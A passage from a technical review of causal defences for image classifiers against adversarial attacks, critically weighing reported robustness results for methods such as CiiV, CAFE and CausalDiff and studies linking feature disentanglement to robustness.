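In Tang and colleagues' defence, CiiV, the instrument is a random mask that imitates the human retina. It keeps many pixels near a chosen point and fewer towards the edges. Nine such points, spread over the picture, give nine views of each image. Tang and colleagues assume that the evidence from a causal feature grows in proportion to the share of the picture that the mask lets through, while the evidence from a confounding pattern doesn't. Writing $F_i$ for the network's features under mask $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for the share of pixels it keeps, they add the penalty

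$$\sum_{i \ne j} \big\|\alpha_j F_i - \alpha_i F_j\big\|.$$

If one mask keeps 60% of the pixels and another keeps 30%, the penalty is zero when the features are twice as strong under the first mask as under the second.

The mask is random, so it is independent of any confounder. But CiiV relies on the proportionality assumption to distinguish causal features from spurious ones, and under that assumption large structures are causal and small local patterns are confounding. Tang and colleagues accept that this leaves out confounders such as the keyboard that usually accompanies a monitor. They argue that this does no harm, because an attacker isn't allowed to add or erase a keyboard. CiiV is therefore closer to a method for removing non-robust features than to one for separating objects from backgrounds.

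With a ResNet-18 and no adversarial training, CiiV was 43.23% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 43.18% for adversarial training with PGD and 0% for an undefended network. On unaltered images, CiiV was 86.89% accurate, compared with 83.94% for adversarial training. Combining the two raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.21%.

Most of this gain comes from the random masks. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, an undefended network scored 0%. Training with the masks but without the penalty gave 18.32% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised it to 23.05%. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image and has no causal component, scored 18.50%. The penalty therefore adds an estimated gain of just under 5 points.

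#### The causal information bottleneck

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, moved the instrument inside the network. They started from the information bottleneck, a method that compresses an image into a representation $R$ which keeps information about the label $Y$ and discards other information about the image $X$. Their objective is

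$$-I(R;Y) + \alpha\,I(R;X) + \beta \sum_{i \ne j}\|w_i - w_j\|,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The instrument is random noise added to the features, and $w_i$ is the change in the network's output per unit of noise in sample $i$. The last term penalises the network when it responds at different rates to different samples of noise.

The noise affects both object and background features, so the new term can't distinguish them. In practice, the term makes the network's response smoother, which could help against small attacks for reasons unrelated to causality.

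The fair baseline for the causal term is the ordinary information bottleneck, with $\beta = 0$. On AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the causal term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.60% to 28.7%. In Hua and colleagues' tests on the same network, CiiV scored 26.33%, well below its result on ResNet-18 but far above the undefended network's 0%. They acknowledge that their method trails adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Against 20-step PGD, their method scored 35.89% and adversarial training 61.20%.

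Even the causal information bottleneck's 35.89% may overstate its robustness. White-box attacks can use the network's own gradients, so they should be much stronger than black-box attacks, which can't. CausalAdv-M, for example, scored 51.82% against white-box PGD and 83.65% against black-box PGD. The causal information bottleneck scored 35.89% and 36.02%. Since access to its gradients barely helped the attacker, those gradients may be misleading, and a better attack might find more errors.

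#### CAFE

Kim and colleagues use an instrumental variable to improve adversarial training. Their method, CAFE, has four steps:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and compare its internal features for an image before and after an attack. The difference is the instrument.
2. Train a small network to turn attacked features into "causal" features, from which the rest of the classifier gives the right answer. A second small network meanwhile looks for distortions that make the first one fail.
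3. Find a small change to the original image that makes the classifier respond as it does to the causal features. This step is necessary because the small network needs both the original and the attacked image, which a classifier in use doesn't have.
4. Train a new classifier with an existing form of adversarial training, plus a term that pulls its predictions on attacked images towards its predictions on these helpfully altered ones.

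Kim and colleagues added CAFE to standard adversarial training, TRADES and three other variants. Each variant is its own fair baseline. These are the results with WRN-34-10:

| Baseline | Unaltered images, without and with CAFE | AutoAttack, without and with CAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.3%, 85.7% | 45.6%, 49.5% |
| TRADES | 86.3%, 83.7% | 49.0%, 50.1% |
| MART | 86.5%, 85.7% | 48.0%, 49.3% |
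| AWP | 83.7%, 84.6% | 50.1%, 51.1% |
| HELP | 83.8%, 83.1% | 50.3%, 51.3% |

CAFE improved every baseline under AutoAttack, and did so again with two other networks and on two other datasets. This is the most consistent evidence for any of these methods. The gain was largest for the weakest baseline and about 1 point for the others.

The causal interpretation is less well supported than the results. An attacker chooses the alteration by looking at the correct label, whereas a college's location isn't chosen by looking at the future wages of the people nearby. To show that their instrument has no direct link to the label, Kim and colleagues fed the feature difference alone to the rest of the classifier, which was then right 0.0% of the time. But a classifier given no information about ten equally common classes would be right about 10% of the time, so a score of zero means that the difference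 points reliably away from the correct class and therefore carries information about the label. CAFE may work simply because helpfully altered images make good training targets.

### Why randomised and purifying defences need special attacks

CiiV uses random masks and noise at test time. Other defences first purify the image, meaning they alter it to remove whatever an attacker may have added. Either approach can defeat a standard attack without being robust.

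PGD and most of AutoAttack use the network's gradient to choose each step. When the defence is random, each run gives a different gradient, and a step that works for one random draw may fail for the next. The remedy is to average over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $f(x,\rho)$ is the classifier's output with random draw $\rho$, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\, L\big(f(x,\rho_k),\,y\big).$$

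CiiV averages several copies of each image, each with different random brightness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.25% with one copy, 43.23% with the default three, and 37.87% with five. Fewer copies leave more randomness, so measured robustness rose with randomness. Tang and colleagues attribute this to fewer copies suppressing more of the confounding patterns, but the same trend would appear if randomness interfered with the attack. They ran several sanity checks, including attacks that use no gradients, but report no attack that averages over the random draws. The 43.23% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of CiiV's robustness.

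Purification adds further problems. The most common purifiers are diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that a gradient passed back through all these steps can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, and that storing every step takes a lot of memory. AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that it is sometimes weaker than the standard version against these purifiers. Some experimenters use a shortcut called BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient by assuming that purification changes the image little.

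DiffPure, a 2022 defence that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its settings varied somewhat between these tests:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* |
| AutoAttack, as in the original paper | 70.64% | *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* |
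| Attack adapted to the purifier | 41–46% | *ADBM* |
| White-box attack with the randomness controlled | 16.8% | *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* |

The last row, from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), is a harsh test because a real attacker wouldn't usually know the random draws in advance. The adapted attack in *ADBM* (2024) removed more than 20 points without relying on that knowledge. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) combined PGD with EOT and found that purifying defences did worse than adversarial training.

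A newer attack, DiffBreak, drops the limit on how much each pixel can change and makes smooth, broad changes that look natural. Diffusion models have trouble removing these changes because they resemble ordinary image content. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while the paper's own defence stayed much more accurate.

### CausalDiff: separation inside a diffusion model

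CausalDiff has the highest reported accuracy under attack of any defence in this section, and it uses both purification and randomness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume the same graph as CausalAdv, where C is the content (the causal signal) and S is the style (the spurious signal). Their paper calls these S and Z, respectively. For a picture of a horse, C should contain the eyes, ears and mouth, and S should contain the coat colour and background.

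#### A test on artificial data

They first tried the idea on 2,000 artificial examples. Each had eight causal numbers and eight spurious ones, all drawn from normal distributions. A random projection mixed the 16 numbers into the input $x$, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of the causal numbers was above its median. They compared four models under 100-step PGD, and measured the average smallest change per input value that made each model wrong:

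| Model | Smallest successful change | Accuracy at a limit of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.38 | 0% |
| Generative classifier | 0.24 | – |
| Causal model, one shared signal | 5.30 | 61.4% |
| Causal model, separate C and S | 6.28 | 71.8% |

Separation helped, but most of the improvement came from the causal model with a single signal, which infers hidden variables that could have generated the input and classifies from them. Classifying this way increased the smallest change that fooled the classifier from 0.38 to 5.30, and separation added another 0.98.

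The limit of 6.4 is also hard to interpret. The causal numbers have a standard deviation of 1, so depending on the scale of the projection, a change that large could alter them enough to change the correct label. In that case, a model that still predicted the original label would be making an error rather than showing robustness.

#### How the image version works

For images, a diffusion model takes the place of the projection. During training, the model sees an image with random noise added and has to predict the noise. In CausalDiff it also receives C and S, which an encoder network extracts from the original image. S multiplies the diffusion model's internal features and C is added to them:

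$$h_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{scale}} \cdot h + C_{\text{shift}}.$$

The training objective is to maximise

$$I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(C;S) - \lambda\, I(X;C,S).$$

The terms reward C and S for describing the image, reward C for predicting the label, penalise information that C and S share, and limit how much detail both keep. The first and last terms oppose each other, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues approximate them with different formulas to keep them from cancelling out.

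They present the separation term, $-I(C;S)$, as a consequence of maximising the information that C and S carry about the image and label. That doesn't quite follow. Their graph makes C and S independent, so this term should be zero. If the two aren't independent, the expansion with the remaining assumptions of the graph is

$$I(X,Y;C,S) = I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(X;Y),$$

with no separation term. The term is better understood as an extra penalty that enforces the independence the graph assumes. Its weight in training is tiny, at 0.00001 compared with 1 for predicting the noise, and much larger weights made the diffusion model collapse.

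Classifying an image takes three stages:

1. Purification changes the image in five small steps so that the diffusion model, used without C and S, considers it more likely.
2. Inference starts from the encoder's estimates of C and S and adjusts them in ten steps until the diffusion model explains the purified image as well as possible.
3. A classifier predicts the label from C.

This is slow. One image takes 4.97 seconds on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary large classifier.

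#### Results and the contribution of each part

The main result is an average robust accuracy of 86.39% on CIFAR-10 across three attacks: 83.01% under AutoAttack with the l-infinity limit, 86.33% under AutoAttack with an l2 limit of 0.5, and 89.84% under StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Accuracy on unaltered images was 90.23%. The best earlier defence in the comparison, a diffusion-based classifier called RDC, averaged 82.38%.

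Averaging across attacks understates how well adversarial training works against the attack it was designed for. The strongest adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 70.90% under the l-infinity attack but only 2.93% under StAdv, which it was not trained on. CausalDiff has the advantage of resisting attacks not seen in training, but its l-infinity score of 83.01% is the figure to compare with other l-infinity results.

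Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, which makes it possible to see where the 83.01% comes from:

| Version of CausalDiff | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| C straight from the encoder, no purification | 91.99% | 0.00% |
| Inference of C and S, no separation penalty, no purification | – | 65.04% |
| Inference of C and S with the penalty, no purification | 91.21% | 69.14% |
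| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% |
| Full system | 90.23% | 83.01% |

In the first row, the classifier used C from an encoder trained to separate C from S. It was almost 92% accurate on ordinary images, but AutoAttack fooled it every time. An attacker can change the encoder's C as easily as any other internal signal. The system is robust only when it searches for a C and S that could have generated the image.

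The second row is the fair baseline for separation, and the penalty adds 4.10 points to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested on 512 randomly chosen images, so the gain is 21 images. It is also the best result among several penalty strengths. Separation probably helps a little, but a gain this small could shrink with more images or a new training run.

Purification contributes more. The version in the fourth row has no causal inference and still scores 74.61%, while an earlier purifier with the same type of diffusion model scored 53.32%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to purifying with only low levels of noise. *ADBM* found the opposite for DiffPure, which became more robust under an adapted attack as noise increased. The two purifiers work differently, so both findings could be right, but the conflict is a reason to test the new purifier with more attacks.

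#### Was the attack strong enough?

The AutoAttack test was stricter than many earlier ones because the gradients passed through purification, inference and classification. But it used the standard version of AutoAttack, which doesn't average over random draws, even though CausalDiff draws new random noise at each step of purification and inference. A separate test averaged over 20 draws but relied on BPDA's approximate gradients. CausalDiff scored 88.48% on that test, which is weak evidence because DiffPure also scores above 80% against BPDA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report an attack that combines exact gradients with averaging, the combination that lowered the results of earlier purifiers.

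On two other datasets, the advantage was smaller or came with lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff scored 56.25% under attack and RDC scored 53.12%, but on unaltered images CausalDiff scored only 65.62% and RDC scored 80.47%. On a set of German traffic signs, CausalDiff scored 80.86% under the l-infinity attack, compared with 74.78% for the best adversarially trained network.

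If the 83.01% is right, CausalDiff is almost 8 points ahead of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey. But the evidence for that figure still comes mainly from CausalDiff's developers, and DiffPure's original 70.64% also looked like a breakthrough until others designed attacks specifically against it.

### Where causal defences stand

Adversarial training still dominates, and all the competitive models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, rely on it, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). The paper also uses diffusion models to supply extra training images and to guide the classifier's features, and reports more robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training, so it is fast and can be tested with standard attacks.

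Researchers continue to add causal components to adversarial training. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that its method, HICAT, reaches 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.46 points above the best method it was compared with. The reported score for CausalAdv-T five years earlier was 54.09%. Both scores are about 20 points below the best in Bunzel's survey, but much of that gap is due to larger networks and more training data. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' comparison, an adversarial training recipe with images from one diffusion model scored 63.28%, and a later recipe with images from a better model scored 70.90%. That 7.62-point difference is larger than any gain CausalAdv or CAFE achieved over its own baseline.

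A developer could combine a causal component with extra data, but neither the CAFE paper nor the CausalAdv paper reports adding its method to a training recipe with generated images. Under AutoAttack, CAFE's gain was 3.9 points over standard adversarial training and only 1.0 over the strongest variant.

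## Are models that separate the features better also more robust?

A design can beat its baseline without separating causal from spurious features well, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether separation helps. Ness and colleagues measured both separation and robustness in the same networks. They trained four designs (CAMA, CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE) on three datasets and attacked each of the twelve resulting networks in seven ways. Networks that separated the features better tended to lose fewer percentage points of accuracy under attack (a correlation of −0.82).

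The correlation is strong, but much of it comes from one design, and separation is only weakly related to accuracy under attack. Studies of artificial images with known features also give mixed results on whether separation helps with new combinations of features.

### Two measures of separation

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no labels for backgrounds or other spurious features, so Ness and colleagues couldn't check directly whether C describes the object and S describes everything else. They instead used two measures, taken from research on content and style, that need only the images and the signals C and S.

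Distance correlation (DC) measures how strongly two signals depend on each other. For signals $U$ and $V$, recorded on the same $N$ images, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the distance between every pair of images according to $U$ alone, and put these distances in a table. Do the same for $V$.
2. From each distance, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results $A_{ij}$ for $U$ and $B_{ij}$ for $V$.
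3. Multiply matching entries, average the products and take the square root:

$$\text{dCov}(U,V) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}.$$

4. Scale the result so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{DC}(U,V) = \frac{\text{dCov}(U,V)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(U,U)\,\text{dCov}(V,V)}}.$$

DC is high when images that are far apart in $U$ also tend to be far apart in $V$. It uses only distances between values of the same signal, so one signal can be a short list of numbers and the other a whole image.

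Suppose C and S are single numbers, and three images give C the values −1, 0 and 1 and S the values 1, 0 and 1. S is the square of C, so C determines S completely. The ordinary correlation is nevertheless zero, because S is equally high at both ends. After step 2, the tables are

$$A = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -10 & 2 & 8\\ 2 & -4 & 2\\ 8 & 2 & -10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 4 & -2\\ 4 & -8 & 4\\ -2 & 4 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

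Leaving out the common factor of 1/81, the products of matching entries add up to 72, the squares of $A$'s entries to 360 and the squares of $B$'s to 144. Therefore

$$\text{DC} = \sqrt{\frac{72}{\sqrt{360 \times 144}}} \approx 0.56.$$

Ness and colleagues define separation as 1 − DC(C,S), which is 0.44 here. A score of 1 means that C and S are independent.

Information over Bias (IoB) measures how much a signal reveals about an image's pixels. A decoder network $g$ learns to redraw each image $x_i$ from the signal $z_i$. For comparison, another decoder gets the same constant input every time, so it can only learn one picture that fits all the images as well as possible. IoB is the average ratio of their squared pixel errors (MSE):

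$$\text{IoB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\text{MSE}(x_i, g(\mathbf{1}))}{\text{MSE}(x_i, g(z_i))}.$$

If the error on every image is 0.08 with the constant input and 0.06 with the signal, IoB is 1.33. Ness and colleagues convert this to 1 − 1/IoB, which is 0.25 here, so the signal removes a quarter of the error. In the table below, "pixel information" is 1 − 1/IoB.

These are the five measurements they took, averaged over the three datasets:

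| Measurement | CAMA | CaaM | CausalAdv | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, 1 − DC(C,S) | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.819 | 0.424 |
| Dependence between image and C, DC(X,C) | 0.442 | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.634 |
| Dependence between image and S, DC(X,S) | 0.711 | 0.493 | 0.128 | 0.587 |
| Pixel information in C | 0.156 | 0.415 | 0.190 | 0.455 |
| Pixel information in S | 0.368 | 0.460 | 0.006 | 0.275 |

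None of these measurements depends on which features belong to the object. Swapping C and S leaves the separation score unchanged, so a network that put the pond in C and the duck in S would score as well as one that did the reverse. An S made of random noise would also get a nearly perfect score. Liu and colleagues, who introduced IoB in 2020, therefore count an uninformative style signal as a failure. CausalAdv comes close to this, since its S removes less than 1% of the pixel error. Its high separation may therefore partly reflect an S that contains little information.

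### Twelve networks under attack

CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE used a ResNet-18 in this comparison. CAMA kept its own generative architecture, without the fine-tuning on test images that had improved its results in the original study. CausalAdv and DICE were trained on PGD attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, while CAMA and CaaM were trained without attacks.

The seven test attacks were FGSM, two versions of CW and four versions of PGD. The PGD attacks took 20 or 40 steps, with either an l-infinity limit of 8/255 or an l2 limit of 1.0, twice the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10. Adversarial accuracy in this table is the average over all seven:

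| Dataset and design | Separation | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CAMA | 0.916 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 13.8 points | 14.5% |
| MNIST, CaaM | 0.016 | 99.6% | 18.3% | 81.3 points | 81.7% |
| MNIST, CausalAdv | 0.715 | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
| MNIST, DICE | 0.743 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 2.1 points | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CAMA | 0.930 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 points | 33.6% |
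| CIFAR-10, CaaM | 0.064 | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 points | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CausalAdv | 0.845 | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 points | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DICE | 0.332 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 points | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CAMA | 0.905 | 15.2% | 9.2% | 6.0 points | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CaaM | 0.315 | 54.7% | 1.7% | 53.0 points | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CausalAdv | 0.896 | 52.4% | 23.7% | 28.7 points | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100, DICE | 0.196 | 52.1% | 22.3% | 29.8 points | 57.2% |

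CausalAdv had the highest adversarial accuracy on every dataset, followed by DICE. CaaM had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest adversarial accuracy each time. DICE's separation score ranged from 0.196 on CIFAR-100 to 0.743 on MNIST, although Ness and colleagues describe separation as largely independent of the dataset.

They then calculated how each measurement correlates with each result across the twelve networks. An asterisk marks correlations with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this strong less than 5% of the time:

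| Result | Separation | DC(X,C) | DC(X,S) | Pixel information in C | Pixel information in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.275 | 0.741* | −0.410 | 0.299 | −0.430 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0.429 | 0.638* | −0.377 | −0.189 | −0.725* |
| Absolute drop | −0.820* | −0.048 | 0.056 | 0.543 | 0.476 |
| Relative drop | −0.720* | −0.343 | 0.135 | 0.437 | 0.597* |

Separation correlates strongly with the absolute drop in accuracy under attack (p = 0.001), but its correlation of 0.429 with adversarial accuracy could easily be due to chance. More separated networks lost less accuracy when attacked, but they weren't reliably more accurate under attack. Ness and colleagues cite the drop as support for the idea that causal disentanglement helps robustness.

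With 20 correlations, about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. Only the correlation between separation and the absolute drop passes that stricter threshold.

Ness and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.741 between DC(X,C) and clean accuracy (p = 0.006) as evidence that a more informative C helps classification, but much of it may come from differences between the datasets. On MNIST, the easiest dataset, all four designs had a DC(X,C) between 0.68 and 0.70 and were more than 95% accurate. On CIFAR-100, the relationship reversed among the three ResNet-18 networks. DICE had the highest DC(X,C) and the lowest clean accuracy, while CaaM had the lowest DC(X,C) and the highest clean accuracy.

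Pixel information in S correlated with lower adversarial accuracy (−0.725, p = 0.008). Ness and colleagues take this as a sign that low-level detail in S harms robustness. CausalAdv has almost no pixel information in S and is the most robust design, but it was also trained on attacks. With so few designs, it is hard to separate the effect of having little pixel information in S from the effect of training on attacks.

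### How much depends on CaaM?

The published tables make it possible to recalculate the main correlation with some of the networks left out. Apart from the first row, these are new calculations, not results that Ness and colleagues report:

| Data included | Correlation between separation and absolute drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve networks | −0.82 | 0.001 |
| Without CAMA | −0.77 | 0.02 |
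| Without CaaM | −0.48 | 0.19 |
| CausalAdv and DICE only | −0.33 | 0.52 |
| One average per design | −0.89 | 0.11 |

Excluding CAMA barely changes the correlation, but excluding CaaM weakens it to −0.48, and it is no longer statistically significant. CaaM hardly separated its signals on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where its scores were 0.016 and 0.064, and it lost around 80 points of accuracy on both.

CaaM's low separation isn't necessarily the reason for its losses. It was designed for changing contexts and has no defence against attacks. Ordinary undefended networks also fail almost completely under strong attacks, so any undefended network with CaaM's architecture may suffer the same fall from 83.6% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10.

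The p-values for individual networks are also too low, because they are calculated as if all the networks were independent. The three networks of each design, including CaaM, share an architecture and a training method. Averaging the three networks of each design avoids this problem and gives a correlation of −0.89, but with only four points, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 11% of the time.

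CausalAdv and DICE allow the fairest comparison, since both used a ResNet-18 and trained on similar attacks, and their clean accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's separation was more than four times DICE's (0.896 and 0.196), but its adversarial accuracy was only 1.4 points higher. On CIFAR-10, its adversarial accuracy was 5.7 points higher. Separation might explain these gaps in accuracy, but so might other differences between the designs. On MNIST, the two had about the same separation and adversarial accuracy.

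### CAMA's small drop

CAMA had the highest separation on every dataset and the smallest absolute drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But its clean accuracy was only 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and 15.2% on CIFAR-100, so it had little accuracy to lose. Under attack, it was right 23.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, about half as often as CausalAdv. CAMA ranks as the most robust design on CIFAR-10 in the main correlation, which measures robustness by the drop, but it ranks third by adversarial accuracy.

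MNIST is a fairer test of CAMA, since all four designs classify unaltered digits well. Without training on attacks, CAMA kept 81.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.3% for CaaM, but this advantage may come from CAMA's generative structure rather than from separating the features better. CAMA's adversarial accuracy could also be too high, because CAMA uses random samples when it classifies an image and none of the seven attacks averages over random draws.

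### The missing baselines

The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ResNet-18, so we can't tell whether CaaM's weakness has anything to do with its two signals. It also leaves out a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, which would show how much of CausalAdv's and DICE's robustness comes from training on attacks. In CausalAdv's original tests, its causal component improved on standard adversarial training by only a few points.

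Later work has had trouble with baselines too. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) studies how well networks with disentangled representations of skin lesions detect images unlike their training data. Its non-disentangled baseline also differs in architecture, representation size and training method. The paper acknowledges that it therefore can't attribute its main finding to disentanglement.

### Which signals count as C and S?

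For each design, Ness and colleagues had to choose which internal signals to measure, and the choices aren't equivalent:

| Design | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| CAMA | The decoder's representation of the label | A random sample of the style that the encoder infers from the image |
| CaaM | Features after attention | The same features after the complementary attention |
| CausalAdv | The directions that the final layer uses | The directions that the final layer ignores, before the added noise |
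| DICE | Features of the image after adding an average of stored confounding parts | Features of the image with its most influential pixels blanked out |

CAMA's C comes from the label, so it can ignore most of what varies between pictures of the same class. DICE's C comes from the whole picture, including the background, and its S comes from the same picture with parts removed, so the two are bound to share information. Some of the difference between CAMA's average separation of 0.917 and DICE's 0.424 must come from where Ness and colleagues took the measurements. They acknowledge that other researchers might have chosen differently.

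### Separation during training

Ness and colleagues also tracked separation during two training runs, CAMA on CIFAR-10 and DICE on CIFAR-100. They report that the score 1 − DC(C,S) fell in both. By their own definition, a higher score means more separation, so the fall means that C and S became more dependent on each other, even though they describe it as the kind of disentanglement that the designs encourage.

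Later in the DICE run, separation rose while accuracy under 40-step PGD fell, contrary to the correlation across networks. Ness and colleagues suggest that the network was overfitting by then. This is only one run, but the design and dataset stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the change.

### Changing separation directly

A stronger test would change the amount of separation in one design and see whether robustness follows. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, though it concerns how well a network separates ten classes from one another, not objects from contexts. The experimenters added a training penalty meant to make the classes less entangled, but it made them more entangled. In their first version, the network could reduce the penalty almost to zero just by scaling up its features. These are the results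 of a corrected version:

| Penalty strength | Entanglement of classes | Accuracy | Robustness proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 92.1% | 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| 2 | 0.488 | 65.7% | 62.9% |

Accuracy and the robustness proxy both fell at the strongest setting, when entanglement was highest. The penalty may have damaged the network in general, so entanglement isn't necessarily the cause. The gap between the last two columns also shrank from 12.3 points to 2.8, so ranking networks by that gap alone would make the most entangled one appear the most robust.

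Most other recent studies compare complete methods without varying the degree of separation, so they can't show how much separation contributed to robustness. For example, *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that its method was more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks than Tip-Adapter, another way of adapting a pretrained network to a few labelled examples. It was also more accurate on two shifted versions of ImageNet.

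### Overlapping features and attacks

Research on superposition measures a different kind of separation, which is how much a network's features overlap inside a layer. Stevinson and colleagues worked out how this overlap should shape an attack. In their artificial networks, a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input, and the network scores each class $c$ with a direction $w_c$. To move an input from class $j$ towards class $k$ as efficiently as possible under an l2 limit, an attacker should use the change

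$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

Each input value changes in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two class directions. If all the directions were perpendicular, the attacker would change only evidence for classes $j$ and $k$, but when they overlap, changing evidence for unrelated classes also helps the attack. PGD's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those this formula predicts, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0.

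A single score for the amount of overlap is less informative about robustness. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. They suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters. When features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, vulnerability dipped even though superposition was increasing overall.

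Making a network more robust can also make it separate features better. Gorton and Lewis found evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, but this evidence doesn't show that less superposition makes a network robust. Training on attacks may likewise have affected how CausalAdv and DICE separated C from S in Ness and colleagues' study.

Gorton and Lewis also used a sparse autoencoder to count the active features in the last stage of a ResNet-18. The average was 126 for unaltered images, 128 after an FGSM attack and 351 after a PGD attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many features at once, although the count depends on how well the autoencoder identifies features in altered images.

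### Neurons with a single meaning

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether monosemantic features are more robust. They pretrained ResNet-18 networks without labels. To make the features more monosemantic, they either ruled out negative feature values during pretraining, so that most features are zero for any given image, or added a sparse autoencoder afterwards.

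They then trained a simple classifier on these features, giving some of the training images wrong labels at random. These are its accuracies on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet:

| Features | All labels correct | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Monosemantic, sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Monosemantic, no negative values | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

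The monosemantic features gave no advantage when the labels were correct but a large advantage when most labels were wrong. They also helped when the test images contained random noise, and they helped more as the noise increased.

A small mathematical example suggests why. Suppose an image has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its label depends on which is larger, but the network can store only one number. A monosemantic network stores $x_1$. A polysemantic one stores $x_1 - x_2$, whose sign gives the right answer every time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare them with

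$$J = \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the averages of the stored number for the two labels and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations. A higher $J$ makes the labels easier to tell apart. The polysemantic number has the higher $J$ when the labels are correct. Wrong labels reduce its $J$ faster, and once at least 25% of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic number does at least as well.

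In this example, the monosemantic network leaves out $x_2$. A network that splits an image into C and S is supposed to keep both and store them separately, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Also, a monosemantic feature isn't necessarily causal. For example, a neuron that responds only to water is monosemantic, but a classifier can still use it to identify ducks.

The main experiments also don't test adversarial attacks, and robustness to noise is a poor substitute for adversarial robustness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that robustness to corrupted images tracked clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat.

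### Unseen combinations of known features

To recognize a duck in a forest, a classifier has to handle a new combination of familiar features. Researchers can test this ability directly with artificial images, because they choose every feature and can leave particular combinations out of the training set. They can also measure disentanglement against the true features. The usual score is 1 if each number in the representation predicts only one feature, and 0 if each number predicts all the features equally well.

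Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and then redraw it. One of their datasets shows simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. They left out three kinds of images:

| Left out of training | Example | Could the networks draw it? |
|---|---|---|
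| One combination of all the features | Small ellipses at certain angles in one corner | Yes |
| Every picture with a certain pair of features | Squares in the right half | No |
| A whole range of one feature | Anything in the right half | No |

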